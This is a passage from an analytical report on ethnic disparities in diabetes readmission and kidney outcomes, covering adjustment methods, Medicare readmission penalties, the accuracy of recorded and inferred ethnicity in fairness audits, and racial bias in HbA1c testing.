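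SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower blood sugar and protect the kidneys and heart, did not exist at the time of the 2002 study. Even in the cohort that Tuttle and colleagues followed to 2020, only 1.2% of patients were taking one at the start, and another 1.2% were taking a GLP-1 drug, a newer class that also protects the heart and kidneys. Humphries reports that disadvantaged patients with diabetes are less likely to receive either class. If that continues, ethnic differences in kidney failure could become larger than those in these cohorts, even among people with the same insurer.

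## Readmission in hospital and insurance records

The Kaiser and VA cohorts followed people with diabetes to see who developed complications. Readmission studies start with hospital patients and count those readmitted after discharge. Some use state hospital records, which include patients with any insurance or none. Others use insurance claims, which contain more information about each patient but leave out the uninsured. Black patients with diabetes are readmitted more often than White patients in most of these studies, while results for Hispanic and Asian patients vary.

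### State records from 1999 and 2006

Jiang and three colleagues at the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) used 1999 hospital records from five states to study readmission within 180 days among adults hospitalized for diabetes-related conditions. After adjustment for patient and hospital characteristics, Hispanic patients were more likely to be readmitted than White patients, whether they had Medicare, private insurance or Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Black patients were also more likely to be readmitted than White patients, but the difference was clear only among those with Medicare.

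The reasons for returning also differed, according to AHRQ's *Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to be readmitted to hospitals*, a summary of the 2005 paper. Within Medicare, Black and Hispanic patients more often came back with acute complications or small-vessel damage such as kidney disease, while White patients more often came back with heart attacks and strokes. AHRQ attributes the gaps more to care after discharge than to care in hospital. This is plausible because good follow-up can prevent many acute crises, but discharge records don't cover clinic visits. The ethnic gaps were also clearer at 180 days than at 30 days, which fits AHRQ's explanation because a return is less likely to depend on the hospital stay the longer a patient has been home.

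In *Scheduled and Unscheduled Hospital Readmissions Among Patients With Diabetes*, Kim, Ross and colleagues (2010) used California records from 2006. Of 124,967 patients with diabetes aged 50 or over, 26.3% were readmitted within three months. Of these readmissions, 87.2% were unscheduled, meaning they were not arranged at least 24 hours ahead. After adjustment, unscheduled readmission was more likely among Black and Hispanic patients than White patients, and also more likely among people with public insurance or from lower-income neighborhoods. Ethnicity did not predict scheduled readmission.

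A scheduled return can be a sign of access to care, because a doctor has often arranged a procedure, and uninsured patients had fewer of these returns. Kim and colleagues classed 19% of unscheduled returns as potentially preventable with good discharge planning and outpatient care, compared with 3.3% of scheduled ones. Combining the two kinds of return would dilute the ethnic gap, because about one return in eight was scheduled, and scheduled returns showed no ethnic difference.

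### Insured adults with diabetes, 2009 to 2014

The 2019 study by Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues has much more detail on each patient. All the patients had private insurance or Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. The data included each patient's diagnoses over the previous year, insulin use and household income, and the size and type of the hospital.

| Group | Hospital stays | Followed by readmission | Rate |
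|---|---|---|---|
| White | 329,264 | 33,683 | 10.2% |
| Black | 89,989 | 11,014 | 12.2% |
| Hispanic | 38,137 | 4,151 | 10.9% |
| Asian | 9,934 | 980 | 9.9% |

The researchers fitted five nested models to see which factors accounted for these differences. Each model adds a set of variables to the previous one. The table shows the odds ratios for Black patients relative to White patients.

| Variables added | Odds ratio |
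|---|---|
| Age, sex, year and a term for each hospital | 1.15 |
| Illnesses, diabetes complications and insulin use | 1.10 |
| Length of stay, earlier admissions and whether the stay was planned | 1.07 |
| Household income | 1.06 |
| Hospital size, ownership, teaching status and location | 1.05 |

The last ratio has a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the small excess that remains. Adjusting for illness produces the largest single drop in the ratio. Heart failure was recorded for 36.2% of stays by Black patients and 30.9% of stays by White patients, and kidney disease for 27.5% and 22.3%, respectively.

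For Asian patients, the odds ratio for readmission was 0.89 in the first model. It rose to 0.97 and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for illness. Asian patients had less nerve damage, lung disease and heart failure than White patients, so their lower readmission rate seems to reflect better health on admission. For Hispanic patients, the fully adjusted ratio was 1.02, which was also not significant.

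The first model already narrows the gap between Black and White patients, from an odds ratio of 1.22 in the crude rates to 1.15. Age and sex probably explain little of the drop, since the two groups' average ages are less than two years apart and women were readmitted about as often as men. Most of it probably comes from the hospital random effect, which gives each hospital its own baseline readmission rate, so that the model compares patients largely with others at the same hospital.

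The researchers had partly adjusted for the hospital from the start, so there was little left for size and teaching status to explain. The ratio in the last row therefore barely moved when they added hospital characteristics, but this doesn't show that the choice of hospital hardly matters.

### Why a smaller ratio does not identify a cause

Adjusting for illness lowered the excess odds by 5 percentage points and adjusting for income lowered them by only 1, but these drops depend on the order of the adjustments, so they don't show how much each factor contributes. If poverty makes people sicker, and sicker people return to hospital more often, then adjusting for illness removes much of poverty's effect before income enters the model. Income might have removed more than 1 point if the researchers had added it first.

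Adjusting for a variable can also shrink the ratio even if that variable does not cause readmission. For example, patients who use insulin had 7% higher odds of readmission, but many of them have had diabetes for longer or have more severe disease, and taking them off insulin would not lower their risk.

*Determinants of hospital readmissions in older people with dementia*, a review, covers a Medicare study in which Black patients with dementia had 37% higher odds of readmission than White patients before adjustment and 16% higher odds afterward. The review describes about half of the excess as "attributable" to exposures associated with racial differences. That is a causal claim, and the adjustment can't establish that changing those exposures would change readmissions.

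Adjusting for earlier admissions is especially hard to interpret. In the data from Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 46.1% of Black patients' stays and 41.4% of White patients' stays followed another admission within the previous year. An earlier admission raised the odds of readmission by 58%. In an invented example, 14% of patients with an earlier admission and 8% of those without one are readmitted, whatever their ethnic group. If 60% of group B and 40% of group A have an earlier admission, the readmission rates are 11.6% and 10.4%, but adjusting for earlier admissions reduces the gap to zero. If group B had more earlier admissions because clinics neglected its members' diabetes, the adjustment has removed the effect of that neglect.

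The same step adjusts for whether the original stay was planned, as 16.5% of stays by White patients and 12.6% of stays by Black patients were. White patients were most often admitted for osteoarthritis, usually for a joint replacement. Patients fit enough for planned surgery are less likely to return, so these operations lower the White readmission rate. If some Black patients with painful joints never get the operation, part of the crude gap reflects unequal access to surgery rather than poor discharge planning.

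Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the risk of readmission from the risk of any admission. A group that is hospitalized more often in general will probably also be hospitalized more often in the month after discharge. They argue that readmissions still deserve separate attention because hospital staff have a chance to act before the patient goes home.

### Comparing observed with expected readmissions

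The same researchers used a second technique, the Peters-Belsen method, which economists developed to study wage gaps. It has three steps:

1. Fit a readmission model using White patients only. This one included age, sex, illnesses, insulin use, length of stay, earlier admissions and whether the stay was planned.
2. Apply the model to every patient. This gives each person the risk that a White patient with the same recorded characteristics would have.
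3. Add up these risks within a group to get the expected number of readmissions, then divide the observed number by it.

An ordinary regression that pools all groups usually assumes that a condition such as heart failure raises the odds of readmission equally in each group. The Peters-Belson method doesn't need that assumption, because it takes the associations among White patients as the standard.

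The observed-to-expected readmission ratio for Black patients was 1.10 across the hospitals that handled 98% of their stays. Their observed rate of 12.2% therefore implies an expected rate of about 11.1%. Differences in illness and the other variables account for roughly 0.9 percentage points of the crude 2-point gap between Black and White patients. The remaining 1.1 points or so, about 1,000 readmissions over six years, are unexplained. A hospital that used this model to predict readmissions would underestimate readmissions among its Black patients by about 9%.

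The study reports the ratios by household income and hospital type. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from those ratios, compare Black and Hispanic patients with White patients in the same row.

| Income or hospital | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Black relative to White | Hispanic relative to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
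| $75,000 to $99,999 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Nonteaching hospital | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Academic hospital | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 400 beds or more | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Rural hospital | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.94 |

Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the excess among Black patients was largest at low incomes and in nonprofit, academic or large hospitals. The last columns of the table don't support this for income, academic hospitals or large hospitals. White patients in academic hospitals also returned more often than the model predicted, so the ratio of 1.16 for Black patients there reflects both a high rate for everyone and an ethnic gap. In every row, Black patients had an excess of 7 to 12% over White patients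 in the same setting.

Income seems to matter more for the Hispanic gap. Hispanic patients had a 9% excess in readmissions over White patients in the lowest income band and none in the highest. Jiang's team likewise found that Hispanic patients from low-income communities had the highest risk of readmission under every type of insurance. Some of these estimates are imprecise, though. For Black patients with incomes of $100,000 or more, the ratio of 1.02 is based on only 4,525 stays and has an interval of 0.93 to 1.11.

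### Hospitals that treat many Black patients

Readmission rates differed more between minority-serving and other hospitals than between Black and White patients in a much-cited Medicare study, *Thirty-day readmission rates for Medicare beneficiaries by race and site of care* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2011). The study covered more than 3.1 million people in traditional Medicare who left hospital after a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia between 2006 and 2008. Across the three conditions, 24.8% of Black patients and 22.6% of White patients were readmitted within 30 days. The rate was 25.5% at minority-serving hospitals, defined as the tenth of hospitals with the highest share of Black patients, and 22.0% at the others.

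After a heart attack, the readmission rates were:

| Hospital | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minority-serving | 24.6% | 26.4% |
| Other | 20.9% | 23.3% |

White patients at minority-serving hospitals were readmitted more often than Black patients at other hospitals. The pattern was similar for heart failure and pneumonia, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for signs that a hospital cared for many poor patients. They concluded that the disparity was at least partly "a systems problem". The Incidental Economist's *The case against readmission payment penalties* quotes this passage as an argument against fining hospitals.

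A strong association with the hospital can still leave most of the ethnic gap unexplained, because the gap also depends on how differently the two groups are spread across hospitals. About 40% of Black patients and 6% of White patients in the study used minority-serving hospitals, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. If those shares hold for heart attack patients, the overall readmission rates would be about 24.5% for Black patients and 21.1% for White patients, a gap of 3.4 points. If only 6% of Black patients had used minority-serving hospitals, their rate would have been about 23.5% and the gap 2.4 points. The difference between minority-serving and other hospitals would then account for just under a third of the gap. The hospital's true contribution could be larger, since hospitals also differ within each category.

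Mills, Gaiser and colleagues analyzed 2016 traditional Medicare records for CMS in *Impact of Hospital Readmissions Reduction Initiatives on Vulnerable Populations* (2020). They covered patients with and without diabetes, admitted for nearly all conditions, and included American Indian and Alaska Native patients, for whom the 2019 diabetes study has no estimate. The unadjusted readmission rate was 19.4% for Black, 16.8% for Hispanic, 15.9% for American Indian and Alaska Native, 14.3% for Asian and 13.8% for White patients.

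Black patients were more likely than White patients to be treated at hospitals with low quality ratings, and were readmitted more often at every rating level. The readmission rate was 11.5% for five-star hospitals and 17.8% for one-star hospitals. These ratings are a poor test of whether better hospitals prevent readmissions, because CMS uses readmission rates to calculate them.

The gap also varies by condition. In *Relationship Between Hospital Team Segregation Index, Heart Failure, and Ischemic Heart Disease*, 20.8% of Black and 21.1% of White patients with heart failure were readmitted within 30 days. For ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, the rates were 14.7% and 12.7%. After adjustment, Black patients had a higher risk only among those with ischemic heart disease who were treated at a highly segregated hospital and did not see a cardiologist.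 Their risk was 20% higher, with an interval that started at zero. Heart failure was the most common reason for admission among Black patients with diabetes, so an audit that combines all conditions could miss gaps that occur in only some of them.

### Medicare's readmission penalties

Medicare calculates an excess readmission ratio for each of the six conditions in its penalty program. The ratio compares a hospital's readmissions with the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients. The calculation adjusts for age and illness but not for ethnicity or income.

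At first, Medicare compared every hospital's readmissions with the national average, which put hospitals with many poor patients at a disadvantage. Mills and colleagues found that 19.4% of patients with both Medicare and Medicaid were readmitted, compared with 12.3% of those with Medicare alone. Congress changed the comparison in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Since fiscal year 2019, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who have both kinds of insurance and compared each hospital with its group's median.

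In an invented example, a hospital has a ratio of 1.08 for heart failure, which accounts for 5% of its base payments. If the median for its group is 1.00, the excess is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.08 × 5%, or 0.4% of base payments. If the hospital is instead in a group with more low-income patients and a median of 1.03, the penalty falls to 0.25%, which saves it $150,000 on base payments of $100 million. Medicare adds the penalties for all six conditions, applies a scaling factor that keeps its total savings about the same as before it grouped hospitals, and caps the result at 3%.

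This grouping helps hospitals with many Black patients only to the extent that those patients are also poor. In the 2019 diabetes study, the gap between Black and White patients was about as wide at high incomes as at low ones. Joynt and colleagues found that markers of caring for the poor didn't explain the higher rates at minority-serving hospitals. So if two hospitals have the same share of low-income patients and give equally good care, the one with more Black patients will tend to have a higher ratio and a larger penalty.

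Some people would object to adjusting for ethnicity as well, because that could excuse worse care. White patients were also readmitted more often after leaving minority-serving hospitals, as one would expect if care there were worse. But a fine takes money that a hospital may need to hire nurses for follow-up calls. The readmission data can't settle this dispute, because they don't show how many of a hospital's excess readmissions its staff could have prevented.

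The penalties that took effect on October 1, 2026 apply to 2,334 hospitals (80%), up from 2,304 (78%) a year earlier (Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). The share is high because a hospital is penalized if it exceeds its group's median for any one of six conditions. If results for the six were unrelated, a typical hospital with enough patients in all of them would have a 1 in 64 chance of avoiding a penalty. More hospitals avoid one than this suggests because the results are related and many hospitals have too few patients for some conditions.

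Parduhn reports that these are also the first penalties to use data on people with Medicare Advantage, who make up more than half of everyone in Medicare, according to CMS. Medicare will add sepsis to the program in fiscal year 2030, after hospitals have received two years of confidential reports that estimate the effect on their payments. Sepsis was the most common reason for admission among Asian patients in the 2019 diabetes study, at 6.6% of stays, so adding it will bring more of their admissions into the program.

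The first penalties came in October 2012, during the period that Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues studied. After adjustment, the odds of readmission were the same in 2014 as in 2009, and the ethnic differences did not narrow. This is weak evidence about whether the penalties worked, because they were then based on patients in traditional Medicare, and everyone in the study had other coverage. According to Wang and colleagues, the penalties encouraged hospitals to sort patients by risk. They count more than 350 published models that predict 30-day readmission.

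### Newer studies limited to diabetes

The diabetes study *Hospital Readmission Risk and Risk Factors* (2023) covers 8,054 patients at Boston Medical Center between 2004 and 2012, of whom 40% were Black, 24% White and 12.5% Hispanic. Among patients whose main diagnosis was diabetes, 22.2% were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 16.2% of those admitted for other reasons. The study did not identify ethnicity as an independent risk factor.

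The difference between 22.2% and 16.2% can explain only a little of the gap between Black and White patients. In the 2019 study, diabetes was the main reason for 5.8% of stays by Black patients and 4.1% of stays by White patients. With a readmission rate 6 points higher, the extra 1.7% of stays adds only about 0.1 points to Black patients' overall readmission rate.

The Boston study also found that patients without an outpatient visit in the 30 days after discharge were more likely to be readmitted. Follow-up may help, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because patients readmitted within a few days had less time to see a doctor than those who stayed home all month. A model used at discharge could not include this variable, since the visit would not have happened yet.

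*Social and Metabolic Characteristics Associated With Multiple DKA Admissions at a Large County Hospital* examined 243 patients with diabetic ketoacidosis at Parkland Memorial Hospital in Dallas, 64 of whom were admitted for it more than once. These 64 were demographically similar to the rest, but more of them had a history of incarceration (26.6% versus 14.5%). With so few patients in the repeat-admission group, the study could easily have missed a moderate ethnic difference.

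In another recent study, *Diabetic ketoacidosis and hyperglycemic hyperosmolar state are associated with higher in-hospital mortality*, heart attack patients with ketoacidosis had 1.8 times the adjusted odds of a 30-day readmission compared with other heart attack patients with diabetes. This could slightly widen the ethnic gap in readmission, because acute metabolic complications in the previous year were recorded for 3.4% of stays by Black patients and 2.2% of stays by White patients in the study by Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues.

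### What readmission leaves out

Death after discharge prevents any later readmission, so statisticians call it a competing event. Many studies exclude patients who die soon after leaving the hospital. The Boston study left out anyone who died within 30 days of discharge, and Mills and colleagues counted readmissions among survivors. Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues required 31 days of insurance enrollment after discharge, which has the same effect. If a patient was readmitted on day 5 and died on day 12, the data would omit both the patient and the readmission.

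Excluding patients who die after discharge can distort an ethnic comparison if death rates differ. Among veterans with diabetes, Young and colleagues found a slightly lower risk of death in most minority groups than among White patients. If the same were true after discharge, the exclusion would remove more White than Black readmissions. For example, suppose 3% of White and 2% of Black patients die within 30 days, half of them after a readmission. Including these patients would raise the White readmission rate from 10.2% to 11.4% and the Black rate from 12.2% to 13.0%, shrinking the gap from 2.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

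Readmission also depends on whether people seek care. Uninsured patients in the Boston study were less likely to return, and the researchers suspect that these patients put off care to avoid the bills. The hospital's records also leave out readmissions to other hospitals. Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues think their study underestimates the national disparity because it excludes uninsured people, who are a larger share of the Black population than of the White population. They may be right about health, but including uninsured people could make the gap in recorded readmissions look smaller, because patients who can't afford to come back would be recorded as not readmitted.

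Readmission rates include only patients who were admitted in the first place, and admission practices change. Turbow, Uppal and colleagues (2022), in *Trends and Demographic Disparities in Diabetes Hospital Admissions*, found that admissions specifically for diabetes and its complications fell from 28.6 per 10,000 US adults in 2011 to 22.0 in 2016. If doctors stopped admitting the mildest cases, the patients they still admitted were sicker on average, and the readmission rate could rise even if care did not get worse. The changes in admission rates did not differ by ethnic group in the states where the researchers could compare them, but ethnicity was missing from too many records for a national comparison.

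The 30-day limit leaves out later readmissions, which may matter more for ethnic differences. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* covers 617,841 discharges of patients with and without diabetes. In that study, 68% of the 30-day readmissions happened in the first two weeks, so a 30-day measure mostly reflects the period just after discharge. Jiang's team found clearer ethnic gaps over six months.

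Brandt, Ding and Dickinson (2015) found in *Methodological Effects on the Measurement of Repeat Hospitalizations* that rates of potentially preventable readmissions vary with the method used to measure them. They say this explains inconsistencies between earlier studies.

Readmission counts also leave out overnight observation stays, which Medicare treats as outpatient care, and emergency visits that end without an admission. Ethnic gaps in emergency visits can be large. *Trends and Race/Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes-Related Hospital Use in Medicaid Enrollees* compared preventable emergency visits for diabetes among adults under 65 in nine states. The rate among Black enrollees was 1.4 times the White rate in 2008 and 1.73 times in 2017.

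Observation stays don't count as readmissions, so a hospital can lower its readmission rate by placing returning patients under observation instead of admitting them, even if just as many come back. From fiscal year 2029, Medicare will use a measure of excess days in acute care after a diabetes stay. This measure corrects much of the problem by counting emergency visits and observation stays along with readmissions, but it will still leave out patients who become ill at home and never return to a hospital.

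## How ethnicity, blood sugar, kidney function and readmission are recorded

Comparisons between ethnic groups rely on several entries in the medical record, and any of them can be wrong more often in one group than in another. Validation studies measure these errors by comparing the record with something more reliable, such as a patient's own account of their ethnicity or a continuous measurement of blood sugar. These errors can hide a real difference between groups or create a false one, so an auditor needs to know their direction as well as their size.

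### Hospital records and patients' own answers

Researchers usually treat patients' self-reported ethnicity as correct. They then calculate how many members of a group are recorded as such, and how many of the people recorded in that group belong to it.

Reid, Obure and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, checked the ethnicity in hospital records for 727,079 births in Florida against the mother's answer on the birth certificate. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares veterans' own answers with what VA staff had recorded by observation. For *Inaccuracies in Medicare's Race and Ethnicity Data* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General checked Medicare's enrollment file against nursing home assessments, in which residents usually report their own ethnicity.

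| Measure | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander | American Indian and Alaska Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members identified, Florida | 90.7% | 91.8% | 80.8% | 57.3% | 28.2% |
| Members identified, VA | 97.6% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 35.3% | 31.8% |
| Members identified, Medicare | – | – | 87% | 76% | 65% |
| Recorded members who belong, Florida | 89.6% | 95.7% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 25.2% |
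| Recorded members who belong, VA | 96.9% | 94.1% | 78.1% | 86.8% | 48.4% |
| Recorded members who belong, Medicare | – | – | 72% | 83% | 54% |

Records of race and ethnicity are fairly accurate for White and Black patients in Florida and the VA, but *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which electronic records identified only 70.9% of Black patients. Records are poor for American Indian and Alaska Native patients everywhere. In Florida, hospitals recorded 30.3% of American Indian and Alaska Native mothers as Asian or Pacific Islander, more than they recorded correctly.

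One cause of errors is that many systems allow only one category per person. For *Differences in COVID-19 Hospitalizations by Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity*, Seto, Nishizaki and colleagues (2022) asked 847 patients at a Honolulu hospital which group they identified with most. The hospital record matched their answer for 94.5% of patients with one ethnicity and 78.0% of patients with several. Native Hawaiian patients had less accurate records than others, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared only multiracial patients. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, 42 of 561 patients at a Kansas City children's hospital were American Indian or Alaska Native according to the survey, all of them in combination with another group, but the hospital's records showed only six.

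The accuracy of recorded race and ethnicity also depends on how a person entered the system. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* reports agreement of 0.80 for active and retired service members but 0.16 for their dependents, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Medicare took most of its race data from applications for Social Security cards, which before 1980 offered only White, Black and Other.

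### How misrecorded ethnicity changes a comparison

How much misrecorded race distorts a rate depends on whether the denominator comes from the same records. Bigback, Hoopes and colleagues (2015) linked hospital records in Oregon and Washington to a registry of people who had used tribal health clinics. Race was wrong or missing in 55.4% of the matching records in Oregon and 44.9% in Washington. Before correction, American Indian and Alaska Native people in Oregon appeared to have 19% fewer hospital stays per head than White people. After correction, they had 7% more. In Washington, they appeared to have 21% more before correction and had 62% more after it. These rates divide hospital stays by a population count, so every stay that a hospital recorded under another group made the rate too low.

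A readmission rate takes both its numerator and its denominator from hospital records. If a hospital fails to record a random 40% of its Asian patients as Asian, its counts of Asian stays and readmissions fall by about the same proportion, and the rate stays about the same. Data from Florida fit this pattern. Hospitals there identified only 57.3% of Asian and Pacific Islander mothers, but the group's risk of severe childbirth complications, relative to White mothers, was 1.29 using hospital records and 1.35 using the mothers' own answers about their ethnicity.

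Wrongly including people in a group distorts such a rate more. For American Indian and Alaska Native mothers in Florida, the relative risk of severe complications was 1.77 using hospital records, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.73 that excluded 1, but 1.00 using the mothers' own answers. These estimates rest on only 20 and 10 cases respectively, so the true risk remains uncertain. Still, an auditor who trusted the hospital records would have reported a significant disparity for a group made up mostly of mothers who did not identify as American Indian or Alaska Native.

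Wrongly recording people as members of a group can also make a real difference look smaller. Young and colleagues found that the odds of kidney failure were 1.9 times as high among Native American veterans with diabetes as among White veterans. If only 48.4% of the veterans recorded as Native American actually were, as in the VA validation data, and the rest had the same risk as White veterans, the true ratio would be about 2.9. The correction would be smaller if the rest were mostly Black or Hispanic veterans, who also had more kidney failure than White veterans.

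An auditor can't safely apply a statewide error rate to one hospital. The typical Florida hospital recorded 73.6% of its Hispanic mothers as Hispanic, but a quarter of hospitals recorded fewer than 57.7%. Reid and colleagues found that misrecording hardly changed the statewide complication rate for Hispanic mothers but often made the rate too low at individual hospitals.

### Ethnicity inferred from names and addresses

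When ethnicity is missing, analysts often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that combines a person's surname and neighborhood. Census tables give the ethnic mix of people with each surname, and the method adjusts it for where the person lives:

Probability of group = (share of surname in group × share of group living in the neighborhood) ÷ the same product summed over all groups

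Suppose 40% of people with a patient's surname are Black and 60% are White, and the patient's neighborhood is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all White Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.03% = 0.012% for Black and 0.6 × 0.01% = 0.006% for White. The probability that the patient is Black is then 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.006), or 67%.

The method distinguishes large ethnic groups well. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordance of 0.93 to 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people, meaning that a random member of a group gets a higher probability of belonging to it than a random nonmember at least 93% of the time. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* warns that the method is not designed to assign an ethnicity to individuals, and omits results for American Indian, Alaska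 Native and multiracial people because they are less reliable.

Inferred ethnicity can still be more accurate than a poor record. Martino, Elliott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Race-And-Ethnicity Data*, tested Medicare's version of the method on 304,804 people who had reported their own ethnicity. For every group, the inferred data were more accurate than home health records and Medicare's administrative data. Medicare's version also uses existing administrative records, so a hospital with only names and addresses shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

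Misclassifying ethnicity usually makes groups look more alike. Suppose a model misses 60% of readmissions among Black patients and 40% among White patients. If a fifth of the readmitted patients labelled Black are actually White, and a twentieth of those labelled White are actually Black, the measured false negative rates will be 56% and 41%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15 because each labelled group contains both Black and White patients. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) prove a similar result for regression in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, and find that it can hold even when overall accuracy is high.

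They also use car insurance data from North Carolina to show that inferred ethnicity can exaggerate a gap when its errors are related to the outcome. In the readmission example, suppose the model misses 40% of White patients' readmissions. Two-thirds of Black patients live in mostly Black neighborhoods, where it misses 70% of their readmissions, and one-third live elsewhere, where it misses 40%. The true rate for Black patients is therefore 60%, a gap of 20 points. If the method labels all the Black patients who live elsewhere as White, the audit finds 70% for Black patients and 40% for White patients, a gap of 30 points.

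Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, offer a way to handle this uncertainty in clinical audits. They weight each patient by the probability of belonging to each group, so the patient in the surname example counts as 0.67 of a Black patient and 0.33 of a White one. The bias in the resulting false negative rate depends on how wrong these probabilities are, on average, among readmitted patients the model missed and among those it flagged. An auditor without self-reported ethnicity can't observe either error, so the researchers recommend assuming a range of plausible errors and reporting the false negative rates that result. If the same group is worse off across the whole range, ethnicity errors of that size can't explain the gap.

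### What broad categories hide

An ethnic category can be too broad even when it is recorded accurately. Luk and colleagues note that "Asian" covers people from more than 40 countries. In the studies they review, South Asian people with diabetes had more coronary heart disease than White people, while East Asian people had less. Both groups had more strokes than White people. A single estimate of coronary risk for all Asian patients could match the White rate, yet be too low for South Asian patients and too high for East Asian patients.

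The average for Asian patients also depends on who uses a clinic. In the Kaiser data, 25.3% of Filipino, 14.6% of South Asian and 16.8% of White members with diabetes had albuminuria. Chinese members' risk was between those of Filipino and South Asian members. If a clinic's Asian patients were four-fifths South Asian and one-fifth Filipino, 16.7% would have albuminuria, and an auditor would see almost no difference from White patients. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 23.2%.

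Merging two groups matters most when one is much smaller than the other. In 2023, new kidney failure from all causes occurred in 334 per million Asian people and 2,258 per million Pacific Islanders. If Pacific Islanders made up 3% of a combined category, its rate would be about 392 per million. That is 1.35 times the White rate, while the rate for Pacific Islanders alone is almost eight times the White rate. An audit of the combined category could find good average performance even if the model failed almost every Pacific Islander.

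Separating ethnic groups leaves fewer patients in each, and many datasets don't allow it. The 130-hospitals dataset, for example, has no separate category for Pacific Islanders or for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

### The 2024 federal categories and their status

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the ethnic categories for federal data, and in March 2024 it revised them for the first time since 1997. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) describes three changes. A single question replaces the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin, a new category covers Middle Eastern and North African people, and agencies must collect more detailed answers. The added detail could let analysts distinguish Filipino from Chinese patients, which the old categories did not.

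Agencies have been slow to adopt the revision. In September 2025, OMB (2025) said the revision was still in effect but extended its deadlines. Agencies now have until September 28, 2029 to change how they collect data, according to the law firm Ogletree. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were reviewing the revision and might not use it. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans.

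In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced that the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, would keep the 1997 categories instead of switching in 2027 as planned, Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported. In September the bureau proposed a rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), to restrict questions on race and other personal characteristics in the ten-year census. KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) describes the proposal as a ban on collecting race and ethnicity in that census.

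Without those questions, analysts would have to use other denominators for rates per head, such as survey estimates, which are less precise for small groups. BISG would also have to rely on increasingly old census tables. A hospital could still ask its own patients for detailed ethnicity and use the answers to audit its models. If it changes its categories, it should keep the original answers, because otherwise a group's risk may appear to change only because different people are counted in it.

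### HbA1c at the same blood sugar

HbA1c measures the share of hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has sugar attached to it. That share depends on average blood sugar, how readily sugar attaches, and how long red cells survive, because longer-lived cells have more time to collect sugar.

*Racial Differences in the Relationship of Glucose Concentrations and Hemoglobin A1c Levels* (Bergenstal, Gal and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a given HbA1c reflects the same average glucose in Black and White patients. For 12 weeks, 104 Black and 104 White people with type 1 diabetes wore continuous glucose monitors. At the same average glucose, HbA1c was 0.4 percentage points higher in Black participants (interval 0.2 to 0.6). By the standard conversion, 0.4 points corresponds to about 11 mg/dL of average glucose.

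Average HbA1c was 9.1% among Black participants and 8.3% among White participants. About 0.4 points of this gap reflected higher blood sugar among Black participants, and the other half came from the test itself. Attributing the whole gap to the test would hide a real difference in blood sugar control.

Some inherited traits have the opposite effect. In *Association of Sickle Cell Trait With Hemoglobin A1c in African Americans*, Lacy, Wellenius and colleagues (2017) found that HbA1c was 0.29 points lower in African Americans with sickle cell trait (one copy of the sickle cell gene) than in those without it who had similar glucose. A variant of the gene *G6PD* has a larger effect because it shortens the life of red cells. In *Impact of common genetic determinants of Hemoglobin A1c*, Wheeler, Leong and colleagues (2017) estimated that the variant lowers HbA1c by about 0.8 points in men who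 carry it. About 11% of African American men carry the variant.

In 2016, Herman and Selvin debated in *Diabetes Care* what Black patients' higher HbA1c readings mean for care. Herman argued that ignoring the difference could lead doctors to misdiagnose diabetes or overtreat Black patients, which risks hypoglycemia. Selvin replied that HbA1c predicts complications about as well in Black as in White adults, so the difference doesn't justify separate thresholds. Both could be right, because a test can rank patients well within each group and still overstate average glucose in one of them.

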